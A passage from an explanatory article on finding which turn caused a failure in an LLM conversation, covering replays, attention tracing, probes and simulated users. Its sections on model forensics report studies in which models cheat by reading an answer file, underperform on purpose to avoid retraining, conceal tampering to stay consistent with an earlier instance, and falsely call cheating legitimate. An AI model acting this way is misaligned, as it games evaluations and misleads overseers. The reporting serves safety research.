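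Tang and colleagues also tried the random-subset method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, which hides sentences from the model and measures how the probability of the phrase changes. In the first collection, it matched the reference links between turns nearly as well as attention did. This method is closer to a replay because it changes what the model sees, but it measures whether the model would still write the same phrase, not whether the conversation would still fail. It took 23 seconds per phrase in one collection and 70 in the other, while attention took about one second.

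### Sources and causes

Tracing the walnut sauce at A8 would probably lead to A5, where the assistant added a green sauce to the menu, and then to the user's request for "something like pesto" at U5. It would probably miss A3, because the summary there doesn't mention nuts or sauces. A3 matters because of what the summary omits, which attention can't reveal since the model can only attend to text that is present.

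A *source* is a turn that supplied content, while a cause is a turn that would have changed the outcome had it been different. The table uses the version of the dinner in which the failure needs both the faulty summary and the pesto request. It also assumes that blanking A5 makes no difference, because the request is still in the context at U5.

| Turn | Source of the walnut sauce? | Would changing it prevent the failure? |
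|---|---|---|
| A3, summary without the allergy | no | yes |
| U5, request for something like pesto | yes | yes |
| A5, green sauce added to the menu | yes | no |
| U6, question about wine | no | no |

Tracing would find U5, the user's reasonable request, and A5, a harmless reply. Someone who took these for the causes would miss the assistant's mistake.

Tracing is a better guide when the assistant copies a mistake from an earlier turn. Suppose A4 misreads a recipe as serving four, and A7 repeats the number. A trace from A7 should lead to A4, and correcting A4 will probably correct A7. Tang and colleagues, whose test set includes 108 phrases with wrong or unsupported content, report that step-by-step tracing made it much easier to find where a wrong value entered the conversation. Even then, the source may not be the cause, because if the wrong number also appears in A5, correcting only A4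 may change nothing.

Broken instructions are harder to trace because the assistant has often forgotten something rather than copied an earlier mistake. An investigator could list the conditions the user set at the start and check which later summaries omit them. This check would identify A3, but only a replay could show whether the omission mattered.

### What changes inside the model

Li and colleagues looked inside Qwen3-14B for signs of an influential turn. They ran 603 single-reply Turn Surgery edits in 118 conversations and compared the edits that raised the final score with those that left it unchanged. The conversations covered three of their tasks: function calls, code and table captions.

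They first measured how much each edit changed the model's internal state. At the end of every later user message, they compared the list of numbers that each layer passes to the next with the same layer's list from the original conversation. The difference is one minus the cosine similarity of the two lists, so it is 0 if they point in the same direction.

| Comparison | Extra change after helpful edits | 95% interval |
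|---|---|---|
| All edits pooled | −0.0043 | not given |
| Each task weighted equally | +0.0055 | 0.0007 to 0.0139 |
| Edits within the same conversation | +0.0034 | 0.0012 to 0.0057 |

The pooled result is in the opposite direction because the helpful edits and the edits with no effect came from different mixes of tasks. The other two comparisons correct for this and show that helpful edits changed the model's state slightly more on average.

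This measurement can't replace a replay, because the investigator has to make the edit and regenerate the later replies before there is a state to compare, which leaves only the final reply and its score to produce. The difference could also come from the text itself, since an edit that leads to very different later replies will change the model's state at the next user message regardless of how the model uses them. And because the scores come from single replays, some of the edits probably seemed helpful only by chance.

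The attention a reply received did not distinguish influential replies from those that made no difference, although using attention would save more work because it requires no edit. Other signals each worked on only one task. Shifts of attention among the earlier replies were associated with helpful edits only for function calls, and the change in internal state, averaged over the later user messages, was clearly larger only for code.

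Li and colleagues also tested whether the changed state caused the better score. After a helpful edit, they restored the original numbers at one layer and let the model write its final reply, to see whether the benefit disappeared. Across two separate sets of captions, the effects followed a similar pattern by layer (a correlation of 0.456), but in the second set the confidence intervals for the layers they had chosen in advance included zero, so the question remains open.

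The attention result is compatible with Tokengeist's high scores, because an earlier reply can supply much of a later answer's content without affecting whether the answer is right. The models and tasks also differed, and Li and colleagues didn't trace attention step by step. Neither group checked whether the turns Tokengeist selects are the ones whose replacement changes the outcome.

### Finding the faulty step in a judge's activations

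Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, also read a model's internals, but their model is a judge that has to name the faulty step from the log of a failed run by other agents. They used the labelled runs in Who&When.

They tested seven open models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. For each model, they trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that scores each step from the model's activations at the end of that step. The highest-scoring step is the probe's answer. The probes identified the labelled step much more often than the models did when asked directly.

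| Method | Short runs | Long runs |
|---|---|---|
| Small models, best of three ways of asking | 11–24% | 4–18% |
| Small models with grafting | 22–38% | 11–29% |
| Linear probes on small models | 37–48% | 18–29% |
| Large commercial models, asked directly | 43–52% | 25–39% |

The second row is *grafting*, a method that uses the model's attention heads, the units that compute attention within each layer. Zheng and colleagues use labelled runs to find heads that tend to focus on the faulty step and other heads that strongly influence the model's answer. When the model reads a new log, the method picks a step by a vote among the first group, then adjusts the second group to push the answer towards that step. For every model, grafting beat the best way of asking on both short and long runs.

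Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models know more about the faulty step than they express. The probes don't establish this, because they were trained on labelled runs and the models answered without that training. A probe could have learned that annotators usually mark early steps, or the steps of certain agents, since a model's activations contain information about both. Comparing the probe with a classifier given only each step's position and agent would show how much of the probe's score comes from these patterns, but Zheng and colleagues compare it only with different ways of asking the models for the faulty step.

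The test sets also seem to be small. The percentages are consistent with 63 short runs and 28 long ones, so each long run changes the score by 3.6 percentage points. Zheng and colleagues trained a probe at two places in every layer and do not explain how they chose the one they report. If they chose the probe that scored best on the test runs, its reported score is too high. A few figures in their text also differ from their results table. The figures here come from the table.

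Even a perfect score would show only that the probe agrees with the annotators, who never replayed the runs. The existence of heads that focus on a labelled step therefore doesn't conflict with Li and colleagues' finding that attention doesn't show which replies are influential. Zheng and colleagues selected those heads because their attention matched the labels, in models told to look for a mistake. Li and colleagues compared attention with replay results in a model that was just doing its task.

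The last row of the table matters most to a developer. GPT-5.6 Terra found the labelled step in 52 percent of the short runs just by reading the log, and Claude Opus 4.8 found it in 39 percent of the long ones. No small model did as well with a probe or grafting.

### Choosing which turns to replay

Even a prediction that is often wrong can be useful if replays check it afterwards. Testing all seven assistant replies before A8 for a drop in the failure rate from 80 to 60 percent would take about 1,040 replays. If a reader of the transcript narrows the likely causes to A3 and A5, testing those two would take about 400. If neither matters, the investigator can test the others.

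Reading the transcript is probably the best way to draw up this list. Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases where researchers had used a natural-language autoencoder to explain a model's odd behaviour. They gave Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5 only a description of each behaviour and asked for five possible causes. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses at least 60 percent of the time. The sample is small, but it suggests that guessing the right cause is often easier than confirming it. Tracing could add candidates when the failure involves a wrong name, number or date, since models often copy these from earlier turns.

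CHIVE already combines prediction with testing. Its agent guesses a cause, tests it with an edit and uses the result to choose the next edit. A complete investigation costs about $1.90 in fees for the investigating model, about half of it for planning and running the experiments, not counting the cost of running the model under test. At these prices there is little reason to rely on a prediction alone for a short prompt. Choosing the right turns to test matters more in a long conversation, where each replay may have to regenerate dozens of replies.

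An investigator who replays only the suspected turns may miss the one that mattered, because readers tend to blame the place where a mistake becomes visible. Replaying a few randomly chosen turns as well guards against this. It also tests the predictor, since a useful one should pick turns that affect the outcome more often than random selection does.

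## Replaying conversations from deployed systems

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose the model, the settings and the task. A developer who learns about the walnut sauce from a customer's complaint has only a log of the conversation, which may not be enough to replay it.

### What a faithful replay needs

The replay has to run the same model on the same input. A log often contains only the messages shown to the user, but the input can include much more.

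| What the replay needs | How it could affect A8 | What may be missing from the log |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version | another version might rarely suggest walnuts | the log gives only a product name, or the provider has withdrawn the version |
| System prompt (the developer's standing instructions) | it may ask for traditional recipes | the application builds a new prompt for each user and doesn't save it |
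| Settings | the temperature affects how often walnuts come up | the application used default settings that have since changed |
| Hidden reasoning | the model may have considered the allergy and dismissed it | the application discarded the reasoning, or the provider returned only a summary |
| Tool results | a recipe search may have returned a walnut sauce | the log shows the search but not the results |
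| Memory and shortened history | a note from an earlier chat may say the user loves walnuts | the log has the full conversation instead of the version the model received |

A different model or prompt can change a failure rate a lot. Aditya Singh and Gerson Kroiz (2026) gave Kimi K2 Thinking a guessing game that it could win by reading the file with the answer. It cheated in 76.8 percent of runs, while Kimi K2.5, a more capable model from the same family, cheated in 6 percent.

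In another test, Kimi K2.5 had to improve an email to investors and discovered that the main client was using the company's product to track an ethnic minority. The model told the investors in 65 percent of runs. The rate fell to 51 percent when Singh and Kroiz removed a sentence from the prompt that described the workflow as automated and rarely checked by people.

The simplest way to avoid gaps in the log is to save the exact request the application sends to the model at every turn and the complete response. For systems with several agents, hamel.dev recommends also recording which agent or tool wrote each message, the message's position and a session ID.

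If the log is incomplete, unedited replays are a partial check. If 15 out of 20 end with walnut sauce, the developer has probably reproduced the conditions that matter. If none do, an input may be missing or the original failure may have been bad luck. Even a failure that occurs 14 percent of the time has about a 5 percent chance of never appearing in 20 replays.

### When investigators can't run the model

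Sometimes nobody can replay the run. In the summer of 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risks of advanced AI systems, sent a small team to OpenAI after a security incident involving OpenAI's agents and the company Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that they couldn't query the model behind about 95 percent of the agents involved. OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't use the model either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident.

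The team also had no direct access to OpenAI's data, although OpenAI provided more of it on request. The roughly 1,300 transcripts they received included the models' raw reasoning, but most were missing a small amount of activity, and an unknown share ended early. The transcripts had no times for individual actions. When several agents exchange messages, an investigator needs those times to work out what each agent had read before it acted. The team estimated the times and checked the method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 actions.

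With these records, Wijk and colleagues could describe the agents' actions and written reasons, but couldn't change an earlier message and see whether the main model would still have acted the same way. The agreed scope also excluded the question of whether the agents would have done something more harmful under different circumstances.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants outside investigators to be able to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. Transcripts and interviews can suggest what caused a failure, but replaying a conversation requires access to the model. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR for an investigation of incidents with its own models. It lasts eight weeks at first, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and allows employees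 to share confidential information.

A developer faces the same problem on a smaller scale when a provider withdraws a model version. Replaying the dinner conversation on the new version can show whether customers are still at risk, but not why the old version suggested walnuts.

### When the user answered a different assistant

Even with the right model and a complete log, the recorded user messages may no longer fit the conversation after an edit. If a new A6 asks whether the guest can eat seeds, the recorded U7 may still be "about eight o'clock", and A8 may then get worse for a reason unrelated to the summary.

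Recorded messages can stop fitting the conversation in unedited replays too, because the assistant also writes new replies there. Comparing edited replays with unedited ones therefore removes some of the distortion, but not all of it if the edit takes the conversation further from the record than chance does.

The developer can keep the recorded messages, have a language model play the user, or stop the replay early.

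| Approach | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the recorded messages | the recorded-user effect | later messages may not fit |
| Simulate the user after the edit | an estimate of the full effect | the simulated user may react differently from the real one |
| Stop at the next reply | the effect on that reply | the replay never reaches A8 |

Stopping at the next reply works best for edits to a user's turn. If the developer changes U5, the model can write a new A5 before any stale message appears. But if the developer changes A3, the next reply is A4, which answers a U4 that the user wrote in response to the old A3. The developer also has to score something other than the sauce, such as whether A4 accounts for the allergy. A good A4 makes a safe A8 more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

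A reasonable compromise is to keep the recorded user messages for as long as they fit the replayed conversation, then simulate the user. Gholami and colleagues built a check for simulated users that flags messages that ignore something the assistant has said. This check could help find the first recorded message that no longer fits. The unedited replays should follow the same procedure.

### How closely simulated users match real ones

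*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people. Both groups played customers in 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, a test of customer service agents, and talked to the same assistant.

To compare a particular habit, such as expressing uncertainty, they took the simulator's rate M and the people's rate H and computed

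similarity = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

Zhou and colleagues scored how similar simulators were to people in style, sharing information, asking for clarification and reacting to errors. For example, if people express uncertainty in 20 percent of their messages and a simulator does so in 5 percent, the similarity is 40. They then averaged these four scores with two others, for how closely the task outcomes and the users' ratings matched.

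On the resulting 100-point scale, the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. Four models trained specifically to imitate users or human behaviour scored lower, from 46.9 to 67.2.

The simulated users were too cooperative. They gave all the necessary information early, and when the assistant made a mistake, they tended to change course quietly, whereas real people would object. This matters for the dinner conversation because the full effect of A3 depends on whether the user notices the missing allergy and complains.

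The gap in task outcomes was smaller. Zhou and colleagues grouped the tasks by difficulty and compared how often the assistant succeeded with simulated and real users. The average difference was 11.9 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.1, 9.6 for GPT-4o, and 8.1 between groups of people. A simulator may therefore give a fair estimate of a success rate over many conversations even if its messages don't sound human.

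A simulator that matches the average for the group could still be far off for a single conversation, because it may make one task too easy and another too hard. The people in the study were playing roles from written instructions, so real customers might differ from both them and the simulated users. Since the simulated users gave overly positive ratings, a developer who uses one shouldn't also use it to score the outcome.

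*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) also finds a large gap across 24 simulators on coding and writing tasks. As a first step towards closing it, the paper combines pairs of simulators with complementary behaviour.

*SimulatorArena* (2025) reaches a more favorable conclusion, that simulators can be an effective, cheap substitute for people in evaluating assistants, particularly if the simulators work from user profiles. But comparing assistants is easier than predicting what one person would have typed at U4, because errors about individual users can cancel out in the comparison.

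A cooperative simulated user can also cause a replay to identify the wrong turn. The first version of *Turnback*, a small tool for finding where a customer service conversation went wrong, rewrote an earlier turn, continued with a simulated user and scored the result. A real customer who got a wrong answer might have given up, but the simulated customer repeated the requirement and tried again. Almost any early edit therefore seemed to fix the conversation, and the search identified turn 1 as the cause nearly every time.

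Unedited replays with the same simulated user should have exposed the problem, because many of them would have succeeded too. In the invented figures used earlier for the full effect, correcting A3 raises the share of safe sauces from 60 to 90 percent. Suppose a simulated user always repeats the allergy, so that 95 percent of sauces are safe with or without the correction. The edit then seems to fix almost everything when compared with the recorded failure, but the unedited replays succeed just as often, so the measured effect is zero. The unedited replays show that the simulated user is unsuitable, but they can't be used to recover the true effect of 30 points.

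### What an edit changes besides its target

An edit can remove information the model needs or make the conversation strange. It can also let the model detect that someone has altered its earlier replies. GPT-5.2 may have detected this when it apologized for the filler that Huang and colleagues had inserted.

*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tests eight models for this kind of awareness. After a conversation, each model must answer "me" or "not me" when asked whether it wrote all of the assistant's text. One version of the question includes a warning that someone may have tampered with the transcript, while another just asks whether the model wrote every word.

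The measure is balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on altered conversations and its accuracy on unaltered ones. A model that always answers "me" therefore scores 50 percent, the same as guessing.

A developer could ask the same question after A8 in both the edited and the unedited replays. If the model answers "not me" much more often after the edit, it can detect that something is wrong with the text. But it may not have detected this while writing A8, since the question may have prompted the check.

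Noticing something odd also doesn't always change what a model does. In the investor email test, Kimi K2.5's reasoning sometimes mentioned that the situation might be a test, but those runs had nearly the same results as the others. However, suspecting a test is different from recognizing that someone else wrote part of the model's replies.

Another experiment by Singh and Kroiz suggests that who wrote a text can matter a great deal. DeepSeek R1 took a mathematics test and found a note saying that someone had deliberately made the questions too easy, to prevent an assessment of the model for use in autonomous weapons. R1 then had to report anything suspicious. It concealed the tampering in 46.9 percent of runs when an earlier instance of R1 was responsible, but in only 7.4 percent when a whistleblowing employee was. For other models, the same change reduced the rate by half at most.

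R1 often reasoned that it should be consistent with the earlier instance. To test whether this affected concealment, Singh and Kroiz resampled sentences about the source of the note until the model wrote something else. The rate of concealment fell from 46.9 to 33.0 percent.

The note was a file in a simulated test, so the result may not apply to replies within a conversation. If it does, it is another reason, besides Macar and colleagues' results, not to rely on a handwritten correction to A3. The developer could instead sample new summaries until one mentions the allergy, then continue from there.

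### Checking that an edit did what it was meant to do

Singh and Kroiz call their kind of work *model forensics*. It tries to establish why a model did something worrying, for example whether it acted out of bad intent or confusion. A paper from the project, *Model Incrimination*, describes a protocol with two steps:

1. read the model's reasoning to find possible explanations;
2. test those explanations by changing the prompt or the environment, with other methods where they help.

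Since nobody knows the true reason for the model's behaviour, the paper relies on independent experiments that reach the same conclusion.

In one investigation, DeepSeek R1 took an arithmetic test after reading that if it scored above 50 percent, it would be retrained to remove its arithmetic skill instead of being deployed. It deliberately gave wrong answers in 60.5 percent of runs. Its reasoning often showed confusion about whether the user wanted a high or a low score, although the wrong answers look like an attempt to protect itself. Singh and Kroiz therefore tried to make the user's wishes clearer.

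| Version of the test | Runs in which R1 underperformed |
|---|---|
| Original | 60.5% |
| With a sentence saying that the goal was to measure its maximum ability | 34.9% |
| With more thorough changes | 4.2% or 6.3% |
| Reversed, so that a low score led to retraining | about 1% |

The third row has two values because Singh and Kroiz give both figures for the thorough changes. The last row shows that R1 could do the arithmetic. Singh and Kroiz conclude that confusion explains nearly all of the underperformance.

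The thorough changes did more than clarify what the user wanted. One set deleted a sentence about deployment, added a comment marking the section on consequences as meant only for developers, and made the documentation longer. Another moved that section to a list of past changes and marked it as removed. Singh and Kroiz say that the consequences still applied in that version, but both sets of changes could have made them seem less important to R1. The behavior might therefore have become rarer even if it was an attempt at self-protection. Confusion is still the better explanation, because R1's reasoning shows it directly.

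The second row illustrates their main caveat: "how can you determine what your counterfactual actually changes?" The added sentence seems to state exactly what R1 had misunderstood. R1 often acknowledged the sentence but reasoned that the documentation mattered more, and still answered wrongly. Someone who tried only this sentence would have concluded that confusion explained less than half of the behaviour.

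An edit can also introduce a new influence on the model. When Singh and Kroiz presented the guessing game as casual fun instead of a serious test, Kimi K2 Thinking's cheating rate fell from 76.8 to 56.5 percent. But the casual version also led the model to treat the game as a puzzle with a hidden trick, which probably encouraged cheating. The serious framing may therefore have increased cheating by more than the 20-point difference.

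Stronger influences can also hide a weaker one. In the investor email test, moving the company from Myanmar to Sweden lowered the disclosure rate only from 65 to 59 percent. After Singh and Kroiz had removed several other reasons for concern, the same change lowered it from 19 to 3 percent. Correcting one of two faulty dinner summaries can seem to make no difference for a similar reason.

A developer who adds "one guest can't eat nuts" to A3 should therefore read the new replies as well as score them. The replies might propose a separate dish for that guest and keep the walnut sauce for everyone else. If the outcome score requires a sauce that every guest can eat, the replay counts as a failure even though the new plan accounts for the allergy.

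Reading a model's reasoning helps only when the developer has access to it. Singh and Kroiz repeated the arithmetic test with OpenAI's o3, and the thorough changes reduced underperformance from 31.6 percent to zero. They are still less confident about o3 because they couldn't read its full reasoning.

Asking the model for its reasons afterwards is a poor substitute for replaying the conversation. After Kimi K2 Thinking had cheated, Singh and Kroiz asked it whether its solution was legitimate, and it said yes in 16 of 20 cases. When they showed it a cheating run or a description of the game from the outside and asked the same question, it never said yes.

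### Simpler routines and what they miss

Many developers use quicker methods, such as the single-question check mentioned at the beginning, because full replays take a lot of work. In an example from hamel.dev, a shopping assistant gives the wrong return policy on turn 4, so the developer asks only "What is the return window for product X1000?" According to hamel.dev, if the answer is still wrong, that proves the conversation didn't cause the error.

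One answer to the single question isn't enough to tell whether the conversation caused the failure. If the assistant gets the single question wrong 30 percent of the time but fails in 80 percent of replays of the full conversation, one wrong answer to the single question would hide the conversation's large effect. A correct answer may be luck, and even a reliable difference doesn't show which turn matters. Rewriting the dinner as one question also puts the allergy right next to the request for pesto, which may remove the difficulty that caused the failure.

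N-1 testing keeps more of the original conversation than full simulation does, and according to hamel.dev, it is often preferable for this reason. Everything before the new reply is as recorded, so the user messages still fit the replies before them.

The weakness of N-1 testing is that the developer has to know where to end the recorded part. In an example from *Turnback*, a customer asks whether an item is in stock, and at turn 3 the assistant says yes without checking. The conversation visibly fails at turn 14. Tests of the last reply keep the false promise in the history, so they show how well the assistant handles the consequences but not whether it would make the promise again. In the dinner example, the developer should end the recorded part at U3 and check whether the new A3 includes the allergy.

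Saved tests of this kind can also make coverage look broader than it is, because many may repeat the same failure with different products or conversation lengths. *Turnback* compares each new test with the existing ones and counts the distinct kinds of failure they cover.

After the trouble with simulated users, *Turnback* stopped replaying conversations. The developer now writes a rule, such as "don't claim that an item is in stock without checking". A language model reads the assistant's replies in order, each with only the messages before it, and stops at the first one that breaks the rule. A person then confirms the result. A ten-turn conversation takes about one to four calls to a small model.

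The tool gives each result a confidence score, which is higher for earlier turns. On conversations that the tool's developer had labelled by hand, results with a score of 0.85 were accurate only about 70 percent of the time. The labels themselves came from reading the conversations, not from replaying them.

Whether the scan finds A3 depends on how the rule is worded. With "don't suggest a dish that contains nuts", the scan would not flag A3, because a summary that omits the allergy doesn't suggest a dish. With "every summary must include the guests' dietary needs", it would flag A3 immediately, but the developer would have to suspect the summaries already to write that rule. The scan can also stop too soon. If A2 had broken the rule and the user had corrected it at U3, the scan would report A2 and never reach A3.

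Gradual drift is also easy to miss, because the assistant may exaggerate a little more in each reply without any single reply clearly breaking the rule. To catch it, *Turnback* suggests asking a model every few turns for a one-sentence summary of what the user wants, then comparing the summaries. In the dinner conversation, an early summary might mention a guest with a nut allergy and a later one only an Italian meal with wine. That difference would be a reason to check the turns in between, although a one-sentence summary can leave out the allergy just to save space.
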